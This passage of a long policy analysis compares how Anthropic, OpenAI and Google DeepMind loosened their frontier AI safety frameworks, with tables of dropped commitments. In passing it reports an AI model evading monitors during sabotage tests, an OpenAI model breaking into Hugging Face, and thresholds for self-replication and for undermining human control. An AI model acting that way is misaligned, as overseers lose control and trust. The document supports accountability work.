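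The declaration gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast, before its current models had clearly met it, and the declaration did not trigger a pause. But it required much less of the company than it once would have. Version 2.2 called for at least ASL-4 security for AI that dramatically accelerated research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, close logging of its AI development and systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and it only recommends the stronger standard to the industry.

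It isn't clear that the declaration triggered even the remaining firm duties. The rules on delay and mandatory outside review apply to "highly capable" models, and a model counts as one if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. Anthropic declared that its rate of progress met the threshold, but the day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not. The duty to delay can also cover a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but Zinner noted that the filing did not identify the future models it referred to. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

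## OpenAI's revisions since the 2023 beta

OpenAI has replaced its Preparedness Framework only once. It published version 2 on 15 April 2025, almost sixteen months after the beta and right before releasing its o3 model. A comparison of the two texts found 14 changes that loosened commitments, leaving aside the approval procedure and a new clause on rivals' releases. OpenAI announced one of these changes and listed three more in the changelog. It explained another only in the main text and did not record the other nine.

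| What OpenAI no longer had to do | Class |
|---|---|
| Hold back a model with a "high" score for persuasion | Announced |
| Hold back a model with a "high" score for nuclear or radiological weapons | Logged |
| Bring a protected model's test scores down to "medium" before release | Logged |
| Hold safety drills, ideally at least once a year | Logged |
| Treat the ability to survive and replicate in the wild as "critical" | Main text only |
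| Test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse | Unlogged |
| Have independent third parties audit its risk scores | Unlogged |
| Send a monthly risk report to its leadership and board | Unlogged |
| Test a model whenever its effective compute more than doubles | Unlogged |
| Search continually for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk | Unlogged |
| Rate a model "high" for helping experts create a new but weaker biological or chemical threat | Unlogged |
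| Rate a model "critical" for letting anyone create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlogged |
| Rate a model "critical" for doing AI research autonomously at less than superhuman level | Unlogged |
| Have dependable evidence that a "critical" model is aligned | Unlogged |

OpenAI introduced its twelve-item changelog with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned readers not to rely on the changelog.

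### Whether the beta changed in between

The beta probably stayed the same until version 2 replaced it. In its February 2025 progress report, OpenAI still described the framework as the document it had published in December 2023, and said the revision was yet to come. OpenAI's copy also keeps the "Beta" label. This evidence does not rule out a small unannounced edit, because the beta had no changelog.

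OpenAI wrote in the beta that it intended to update its risk levels frequently, but it left them in place for sixteen months and then rewrote nearly all of them at once. This made the changes harder for outsiders to follow than a series of small revisions would have been.

### The loosenings OpenAI listed

Under the beta, OpenAI scored every model as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk, once without its protections (which the beta called mitigations) and again with them. It could release a model only if the second score was medium or below.

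Persuasion was one of the four areas. A model scored high if its content could be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In version 2, OpenAI removed the area and chose to handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI disclosed this change in both the changelog and the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

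OpenAI's reason was that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which covers only catastrophes. Most influence campaigns do fall outside that definition. But in the beta, OpenAI described critical-level persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and it did not explain why it no longer considered that catastrophic.

Outside readers disagreed about the removal. thezvi objected that people might never undo the harm from a very persuasive AI, because it would have persuaded them not to. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared the two texts in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought dropping the category was right but remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

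OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds that would block a release. It argued that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to expect less danger from a chatbot, but they also mean OpenAI would find it hard to notice if the danger grew.

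The changelog entry on risk levels is less convincing. OpenAI said it had dropped "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, but "medium" was the highest risk level at which the beta allowed release. OpenAI replaced that limit with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

In another entry, OpenAI acknowledged a flaw in the old method, which measured the risk of a model with safeguards by running the same tests again. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions would also refuse the test questions and get a reassuring score, even if a user with a jailbreak could still extract the answers. Version 2 has a better test, because it requires OpenAI to assess how well each safeguard works. However, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, OpenAI did not say how much assurance is enough. Outsiders therefore no longer have a fixed limit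 to check, as they did under the old method.

OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize" safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack its safeguards, but version 2 does not require any drills. Red-teaming is also a poor substitute because it tests the software, whereas the beta's drills were meant to test the company, including how it would respond to an emergency under pressure from "our business or our culture".

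OpenAI was less clear about self-replication. The beta rated a model critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with little human instruction, and barred further development until OpenAI reduced the risk. In version 2, self-replication is a Research Category, and the listed response is to convert it into a Tracked Category, so OpenAI would have to revise the framework before the ability counted as a threshold. OpenAI explained in the main text that its understanding of the threat was not yet mature enough, but the changelog lists self-replication among the new research areas without mentioning that the beta had tracked it.

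### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed in April 2025 that OpenAI had narrowed a testing requirement and left this out of its list of changes. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported his criticism along with his praise for the update as a whole.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of material. A tester might fine-tune a model on laboratory protocols to see how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. This can reveal abilities that do not show up under ordinary questioning.

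In the beta, OpenAI promised that for all its evaluations of unprotected models, it would run tests on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". In version 2, OpenAI says testing should depend on how much access attackers are likely to have, and gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI keeps the weights of most of its leading models private, so the new wording lets it skip testing fine-tuned versions of most of the models the framework was written for.

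Adler was right that changing one technique from required to conditional loosened the policy, and the changelog does not disclose the change. In the nearest entry, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and says that it will consider a range of techniques.

The change is defensible because people who can use a model only through OpenAI's service cannot fine-tune it unless OpenAI lets them, and version 2 treats enabling fine-tuning as a change that can require new tests. OpenAI also still has to test a version that almost never refuses, which removes one common reason a model appears less capable than it is. But someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them freely. Under the beta, scores for unprotected models helped determine how much security OpenAI needed against theft, so the tests were useful even for models it never planned to share.

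Stein-Perlman added that OpenAI had never followed the fine-tuning part of the promise. If so, the revision made the text match the company's practice. The missing entry would then be worse in one respect, because recording the change would have required OpenAI to acknowledge that it had not been keeping a commitment.

No direct reply from OpenAI to Adler seems to be on record. When CyberScoop asked the company about its testing policies after the release of GPT-4.1, a spokesperson pointed to passages in version 2. Adler's complaint was about fine-tuning as a way of testing, but that exchange concerned whether a model that OpenAI has fine-tuned and put on sale needs its own full safety tests. Under version 2, such a model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures if the model it came from was below the "High" threshold and there is no sign of a significant jump in ability.

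### Audits, monthly reports and the doubling rule

Three other commitments in the beta would have produced regular evidence about risk. OpenAI softened one and dropped two, and the changelog lists none of these changes.

OpenAI has softened its commitment to independent audits. In the beta, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its risk scores and protections by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would decide how often, so audits might have been rare, but they were required. In version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It can therefore go without outside evaluation indefinitely if it never decides that a release needs it. Version 2 still requires third-party audits of security controls for High models, but those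 auditors check defences against theft and intrusion, not whether OpenAI has judged a model's dangerous abilities correctly.

Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest", because in his view OpenAI had ignored the audit promise as well. This is a fair defence of the change, but outsiders can still hold a company to a public promise it hasn't kept, and the same defence would excuse deleting any commitment a company has broken.

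Version 2 dropped the monthly reports that the beta had assigned to OpenAI's Preparedness team. Those reports were to go to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board, and to cover test results, signs of misuse, possible new risks and forecasts. The recipients could change the schedule, so OpenAI might have made the reports less frequent without revising the framework. In version 2, the regular reports are tied to releases. Staff write one on a model's capabilities and, if the model needs safeguards, another on those, and both go to the SAG. The board's safety committee can ask for information, but nobody has to send it a report on a fixed schedule.

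The difference matters most between releases, when a company may be training a dangerous model that it does not plan to sell for months. With monthly reports, directors would regularly have had a chance to learn about such a model early, but now they have to know enough to ask about it.

Version 2 does not name the Preparedness team, whose work was one of the beta's five key elements. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Disbanding the team would not by itself breach version 2, but under the beta it would have left nobody to carry out most of the procedure.

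**OpenAI dropped its promise to test models at each doubling of effective compute.** In the beta, it promised to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's interval was looser, allowing a fourfold increase between tests. If a new model finished training with a little over 16 times the effective compute of the last one tested, the beta's rule called for about four rounds of tests along the way. Under version 2, OpenAI has to test before release, and it selects a checkpoint to test during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the unfinished model could pose a severe risk.

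OpenAI did give a reason why compute had become a less useful guide, saying in the announcement that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". That is a good argument for adding other triggers, but it does not explain why OpenAI removed this one, since large training runs still happen. A reader would hardly guess from the relevant heading, "Scalable evaluations to support more frequent testing", that OpenAI had removed a rule on testing frequency.

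The new approach depends on OpenAI predicting which unfinished models are dangerous. In a related case, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. The doubling rule might not have prevented this, but it did not depend on such predictions.

Employees may also have found these commitments hard to keep track of. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, quotes a former employee on the company's safety procedures: "I could never really tell what we had promised". A complete changelog would have helped both staff and the public.

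### Thresholds that moved without an entry

OpenAI rewrote its definitions of the abilities that trigger its protections, making some stricter and others looser. The changelog describes in general terms what "High" and "Critical" now mean, but it does not compare the new definitions with the old.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Helps an expert create a new threat, or someone with basic training create a known one | Only the second, compared with tools available in 2021 | Harder to reach through help to experts |
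| Biological and chemical, Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process itself | Only the first and last | Harder to reach |
| Cyberattacks, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | The first now covers "many hardened real-world critical systems"; the second is the same | Easier to reach |
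| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Harder to reach |

thezvi judged that OpenAI had strengthened its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The fixed 2021 baseline supports him, because it stops the comparison from becoming easier to pass as everyday tools improve. But the definitions lost two routes to a higher rating. The beta treated help in creating even a weak new weapon as high risk, and OpenAI explained that such a weapon was an early sign of catastrophic ones. In version 2, a new threat counts only if it is highly dangerous, and a model that can help create one is already rated Critical.

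The change for AI research is the largest. The beta's example was a model that could independently find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency, which a system could do well before it was superhuman. Version 2's alternative test, a sustained fivefold speed-up, would be met late. If a generation of progress takes four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, a company will go through about three generations of models while it waits three months to confirm the trend. OpenAI calls the speed-up test a lagging indicator and has the superhuman-researcher test as an earlier warning, but that test is also very hard to meet.

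The cyberattack threshold became stricter because a model would reach it sooner. No model is likely to break "all software projects", but one that breaks many well-defended systems is much more plausible. The edit mattered in 2026, when OpenAI used the new wording to rate a model Critical for the first time, though thezvi had thought the threshold was essentially unchanged.

OpenAI also dropped the beta's continuous search for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet identified. In version 2, it reviews its categories periodically or when it learns something significant. thezvi argued that this defeats the purpose, since OpenAI now adds a risk only after someone has recognised it. Stein-Perlman was glad OpenAI removed the category, because he thought it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it.

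OpenAI's changelog, like Anthropic's, also omits some improvements. In version 2, OpenAI promised to publish test results and its reasons for each major release, and extended the framework to important AI agents that it uses only internally. The changelog lists neither change, which again suggests incomplete summarising more than concealment.

### A second framework for the law

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to some of the risks it had removed a year earlier. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of risk and includes nuclear and radiological weapons in another. Someone who saw only the list might conclude that OpenAI had restored both to their old status.

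OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels of ability for it, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than tests before release. For weapons, the upper levels of ability cover only biological and chemical threats. A model that was extremely persuasive, or very helpful to a nuclear weapons programme, would therefore not reach any specific threshold in either document. The new framework does include a general duty not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

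### Astra and the update that was supposed to come first

In version 2, OpenAI described safeguards for High models at length but specified none for Critical models, the most dangerous category. It said that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". It also said that until it had specified a Critical standard, it would "halt further development" of any model at that level.

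An OpenAI model reached the Critical level of cyber capability before OpenAI updated its framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, after a few days of test results. On 18 August, OpenAI still described changes to the framework in the future tense. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

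OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 by early December 2026. The update therefore did not change the text before the first Critical rating, and apparently has not changed it since.

OpenAI technically broke no promise, because "we expect to" is a forecast. But OpenAI was forecasting its own work and telling readers when to expect the missing rules. Anthropic at least recorded its decision to drop a similar but firmer promise on ASL-4, while OpenAI's assurance lapsed without the company having to record anything.

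The duty to halt is a firmer commitment, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met it. The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also stopped Astra work that did not meet its new security rules but let the rest continue. This satisfies version 2 if those rules amounted to a Critical standard. But if the standard also had to cover misuse by customers, OpenAI had not published such a standard when the work continued.

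OpenAI could also argue that the duty did not apply until 1 September, when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. Before then, it had said only that it could not rule this out. But version 2 requires extra safeguards even for models "forecasted to reach" that level. An outsider cannot settle the question, because version 2 does not say what a Critical standard must contain or whether OpenAI must publish it.

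The release decision is equally hard to check. OpenAI said, in version 2's words, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also has other layers of protection, but the framework gives no standard for judging whether 91.5% is enough for a model of this kind.

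One of the unlogged deletions from 2025 was the beta's requirement for "dependable evidence" that a Critical model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks unless told to. Version 2 says only that OpenAI's approach to such models will need to withstand misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports encouraging results on alignment, including fewer signs of serious misbehaviour from Astra than from Sol in simulated coding work. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to sabotage tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It is debatable whether these results would have counted as dependable evidence, but OpenAI no longer had to show that they did.

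OpenAI's practices did become stricter that summer. It began to monitor every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI may reasonably have put these protections ahead of rewriting its framework, which might have turned out badly if drafted during an emergency.

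However, the Critical category had existed since December 2023, so OpenAI had more than two and a half years to write rules for it. The yearly review that version 2 requires was also due by April 2026. OpenAI does not have to publish the review's outcome, so outsiders have no way to know under the framework whether anyone raised the missing section.

Because the new rules are in blog posts, OpenAI can relax them without the SAG review that a change to the framework requires. OpenAI has also made the framework less prominent than one of the posts. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, found on 19 August that OpenAI's reorganised safety page no longer featured the April 2025 framework, although that framework was still in force. The page now featured the previous day's post on pacing.

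OpenAI can keep a detailed public record of changes. In September 2026 alone, it listed six dated changes to Astra's system card, including a correction to a set of health scores. For the framework, it has published a statement of intent and further descriptions of its practices. The most recent description, *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November, covers safeguards in research, internal use and public release, which are much the same topics OpenAI said in August that the revised framework would cover.

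## Google DeepMind's revisions since May 2024

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. A comparison of the four versions found 15 changes that loosened it. The company did not announce or log any of them, and it recorded only one, which it explained in a footnote.

According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026), version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September. Google's October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* also uses the kinds of threshold defined in that version.

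### The record Google DeepMind kept

The old versions are easy to find. Google DeepMind lists all four versions with their dates on its Frontier Safety page, and each new version links to the earlier ones. It published no redlined copies showing the edits, and its descriptions of the changes give little detail.

| Version | Pages | Announcement | Record of changes in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
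| 2.0 | 9 | Blog post with three "key updates" | One corrected web link; two footnotes explaining changes |
| 3.0 | 16 | Blog post | None, apart from links to old versions |
| 3.1 | 20 | Two paragraphs added to the post about version 3.0 | List of six changes |

Google DeepMind corrected a link to Google's AI Principles in version 2.0 and recorded the date of the correction, 21 March 2025, but it did not record that the same version had dropped the testing schedule.

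The announcement of version 3.1 was easy to miss. It was a short notice that Google DeepMind added near the end of its post about version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), seven months after publishing the post. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 was the only version without a press release.

The table below lists the 15 loosenings. The old wording counts as soft if the company had only said that it "aimed" to do something, that developers "should" do it, or that it would do it "as appropriate".

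| Version | What Google DeepMind dropped | Old wording | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Soft | Unlogged |
| 2.0 | Pausing, or otherwise ensuring that no model crosses a threshold unprotected | Firm | Unlogged |
| 2.0 | A threshold for AI that can pay for and run copies of itself | Firm | Footnote only |
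| 2.0 | A threshold for helping experts create new biological threats | Firm | Unlogged |
| 2.0 | Applying the framework whatever other companies do | Soft | Unlogged |
| 3.0 | A threshold for automating cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations | Firm | Unlogged |
| 3.0 | Counting a model that could greatly speed up AI research but has not yet done so | Firm | Unlogged |
| 3.0 | Having a governance body approve the response when a model sets off a warning | Firm | Unlogged |
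| 3.0 | Updating the safety case for a model after release | Firm | Unlogged |
| 3.0 | Publishing substantive revisions | Soft | Unlogged |
| 3.0 | Safety cases and tests of safeguards against deceptive AI | Soft | Unlogged |
| 3.1 | Assessing every new frontier model before its first external release | Firm | Unlogged |
| 3.1 | Reassessing a new version whenever its abilities have materially grown | Firm | Unlogged |
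| 3.1 | Reviewing the risks before large-scale internal use of a model that can accelerate AI research | Firm | Unlogged |
| 3.1 | Updating the framework at least once a year | Firm | Unlogged |

A safety case is a written argument, open to checking, that a model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

### One clause through four versions

The clause on pausing shows how much work the comparison takes. Version 1.0 said that if a model set off the company's early warning tests before the right protections were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. The company could choose the method, but no model was to reach a threshold without appropriate security, or be deployed past one without appropriate safeguards.

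In version 2.0, Google DeepMind no longer commits to a fixed result and says only that its response "may involve" a hold. The trigger has also changed, from protections not being ready to the readily available ones possibly not being enough. Part of the old result survives in another section, where Google DeepMind says it will make a model past a threshold generally available only after a governance body has found the safety case adequate. That rule does not cover limited releases, and there is no similar rule for security.

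Version 3.0 has no sentence about a hold, and the terms "on hold", "pause" and "halt" do not appear in it. To see whether it contains an equivalent duty, a reader has to check the passages on response plans and acceptable risk, and the separate release rules for misuse and for AI research.

Those passages contain a partial substitute. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) applies the approval rule to all external releases, which is stricter than before. It allows further development of a model past a threshold if the model's security reaches the recommended level, or if the company judges the security adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches what rivals apply to similar models. This implies that development should otherwise stop, but the company does not say it would stop.

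The list of conditions in version 3.0 begins with "if, for example", which allows for other grounds. Version 3.1 drops "for example", a small tightening that isn't listed in the changelog.

Deleting the sentence in version 3.0 did not loosen any commitment, because "may involve" had already left the company free to carry on. Comparing only versions 2.0 and 3.0 would therefore have revealed no loss. Comparing versions 1.0 and 3.1 would have revealed one, but dating it to February 2025 requires every version in between.

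### How often models must be tested

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind was "aiming to" test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. In a footnote, it estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The sixfold interval was already looser than Anthropic's fourfold interval or OpenAI's doubling rule.

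Nine months later, the company said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It gave no reason for dropping the figures, either in the document or in its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

The rule in version 3.0 is firmer. The company assesses each new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions if they are materially more capable. Outsiders can check this rule more easily because they can see a release, but could never see a sixfold increase in effective compute. However, a model that stays inside the company has no release to trigger the assessment, though a compute schedule would have covered it. For such models, version 3.0 says only that parts of the assessment happen at "various moments" during development.

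### Thresholds and security levels

Version 1.0 had seven capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels. One covered AI that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. The company removed it in version 2.0 and said in a footnote that the new section on deceptive AI covered most of the advanced risk. This is the only loosening in the table that the company acknowledged.

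Google DeepMind did not acknowledge that the same revision also dropped a biological weapons threshold. Version 1.0 had separate thresholds for helping amateurs make known biological weapons and for helping experts invent new ones. Version 2.0 has one threshold, for helping an actor with few resources cause mass casualties. This threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but helping a well-resourced team of experts no longer meets it.

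In version 3.0, the company removed a threshold for AI that could drastically cut the cost of attacking organisations with weak computer security. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. This may explain the removal, but readers could not have learned from that statement that a threshold was gone.

Version 3.0 also dropped two figures. Version 2.0 had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI progress "substantially accelerating", and had set the threshold for help with major cyberattacks at a tenfold cut in cost or resources. Version 3.0 refers instead to "historical rates" and harm "at severe scale". These edits are not in the table because outsiders can't tell whether they raised or lowered the thresholds, but they do make it harder to check whether a model has reached them. METR could compare its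 estimate of 1.97 for Anthropic's research speed-up with a threshold of 2, but Google's threshold no longer has a number.

A smaller edit to the threshold for accelerating AI research had a clearer effect. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A model now meets the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, so the threshold no longer provides advance warning.

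The recommended security levels, by contrast, became stricter. Since version 2.0, they have followed the RAND scale, with level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks and levels 3 and 4 for the two AI research thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) raises the recommendation for all the misuse thresholds to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Anthropic had narrowed its own insider standard a year earlier. Google DeepMind logged the move to "2+" but left it out of its blog notice.

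### Protections that depend on other companies

In version 2.0, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 1.0 had no such condition. One reader asked whether a policy with this disclaimer could fulfil the safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

The company came close to disclosing this in its announcement. It described security as a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. But it presented this as a reason for everyone to improve security, and did not mention that it might not follow its own framework.

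Google DeepMind tightened its policy in version 3.0 by removing the disclaimer, and did not record that change either. It also added narrower comparisons with rivals. When deciding whether to release a dangerous model, it may now consider whether another company already offers a similar one with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk.

The reason for accepting lower security changed too. Version 2.0 gave the example of a model no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 instead compares the model with publicly available ones "that have weaker security applied", so other developers' weaker security now helps justify the decision.

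*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI analysis, found similar reasoning in the frameworks of six companies. It accepts that the comparison is often appropriate, because comparing shows how much a model adds to the existing danger. But a company would have to verify that a rival's safeguards really are weaker, and it may lack the information to do so. The comparison also risks the "race to the bottom" that Anthropic feared in 2023.

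### What "more detail" covered in version 3.1

Version 3.1 includes the company's first changelog, and none of its six items describes a loosening. One reads "Included more detail on our risk management process", and the added detail includes exceptions to rules that version 3.0 had stated without any. Rijo classed that item as editorial, which is a fair reading of its wording.

A footnote makes an exception that allows the company to skip the full assessment for a "low-risk" external release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A governance body must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had crossed a threshold. This is sensible, because a small group can do limited harm and may find problems before the public does. But the glossary sets no maximum size for such a release.

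Another exception concerns new versions of a model. Version 3.0 required a further assessment after a material increase in a model's abilities, because the increase might have undermined the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 requires that assessment only if the company also believes the increase could undermine those reasons. Google DeepMind could call this a clarification, since version 3.0 already let it reuse earlier work that was still appropriate. But whether it runs the full assessment now depends partly on what it expects to find, and it may run lighter tests to help it decide.

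The rule on internal use lasted less than seven months in its original form. In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues announced that models able to accelerate AI research would need a safety review before large-scale internal deployment as well as before external launch. In version 3.1, the internal review applies to "high-risk" deployment, meaning uses that could enable severe harm. The new rule covers small but dangerous projects that the old one did not, but it also lets the company use a model that can accelerate AI research widely without a review if it considers the uses safe.

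In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised that the framework would be "updated" at least once a year. Version 3.1 changes "updated" to "reviewed". This is the least important of the four loosenings, because a required update could have changed nothing of substance.

The revision also strengthened the framework. It introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for "significant" harm that falls short of "severe". One covers weapons, and the other covers models that might be stealthy enough to undermine human control. The company had called its approach to the second danger "illustrative only" in version 3.0, but it now promises periodic risk assessments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praised the new levels but noted that the company had not explained how significant harm differs from severe harm. Its account of what was new omitted all four loosenings.

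### Whether an exploratory text can be loosened

Google DeepMind has a reasonable defence of the changes in version 2.0, because it had presented version 1.0 as exploratory. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models and aimed to have the framework fully implemented by early 2025. The company published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, so version 1.0 may never have been fully in force. On this view, the company was replacing a draft and had less to loosen than Anthropic or OpenAI.

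The defence rebuts the charge of broken promises, but version 1.0 was more than a draft. When Google DeepMind announced version 2.0, it said it had already implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0.

Critics had objected to the tentative wording from the start. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* criticized the document for often using "aim" and never using "commit". The critique called the testing plans reasonable, but called for firm commitments in addition to descriptions of what the company expected to do.

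Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, missed the tentative wording and reported that the company's models "will be reevaluated" at each sixfold increase in computing power. Anyone who relied on that report would have thought the schedule was a rule, but when it disappeared, the company could truthfully have said that it had never promised one.

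Soft wording also makes it hard to decide what counts as a loosening. Version 1.0 did not assign a security grade to any threshold, so version 2.0 did not lower a requirement when it recommended only level 2 on the RAND scale for weapons and cyberattacks. The recommendation still looks like a drop because the lowest grade above standard practice in version 1.0 was roughly level 3.

The rules for a model that triggers a warning while still far from a threshold raise the same problem. In version 3.0, the company's response "may involve" extra testing. In version 3.1, it "may include updating the alert threshold", so the company can respond to a warning by changing the point that triggers it. This change is worrying, but it is not in the table because neither version required any particular response.

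Even identifying the commitments in such documents takes research. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to, and they assessed only one version of each.

The defence also gets weaker with each revision. Google DeepMind still called the whole framework exploratory in version 2.0, but in version 3.0 it kept that word only for the parts on manipulation and misaligned AI. All four loosenings of April 2026 changed rules outside those parts, and the company had stated each of those rules firmly.

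## Loosening without a new version

A company can weaken a commitment without editing the policy that contains it, either by choosing a laxer reading of an unclear sentence or by changing the tests or models that a rule covers. It can also use an exception it wrote in advance, which does not count as a loosening but still reduces protections. In each case the version number stays the same and a redline would show no change.

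### Who decides what an unclear sentence means

In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic made the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive responsible for deciding what the text meant wherever it was "unintentionally ambiguous". The company would then "aim" to clarify the wording in the next update.

Interpreting the text was much easier than amending it, because it needed only one executive's judgement and did not have to go through the board. The footnote did not require Anthropic to tell the board, the trust or the public which reading it had chosen, and there was no deadline for the next update.

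In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide what reducing "most insider risk" required. It amended the policy and announced the change. If it had instead decided privately that the phrase had never covered engineers with access to model weights, its security standard would have narrowed just as much, but outsiders would have seen no change in the text.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered. It names nobody to interpret unclear requirements, so that job presumably falls to the leadership, which makes all final decisions.

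Courts settle disputes about what contracts mean, but Gallagher noted in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can settle such disputes about these policies before a company releases a model. The companies would have trouble denying this, even though Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which criticizes them.

### The disputed requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex

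In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cyberattack ability. For this threshold, a table of risks and safeguards in OpenAI's framework calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company, and refers to an appendix for details. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from escaping human control during such use.

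That entry contains no condition, but the risks column lists the corresponding danger as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

Critics took the entry to apply to every model rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI held that it applies only to those that also have long-range autonomy, which the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the entry's wording was ambiguous, and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

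OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards appear under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each one addresses a particular risk. A model that cannot act alone for long cannot pose the risk this safeguard addresses, so the safeguard is of little use.

But the critics' reading fits the rest of the document better. In its section on long-range autonomy, OpenAI already lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a possible requirement for models that have this ability and are High in any category. The cyberattack entry would add little if it applied only to the same models.

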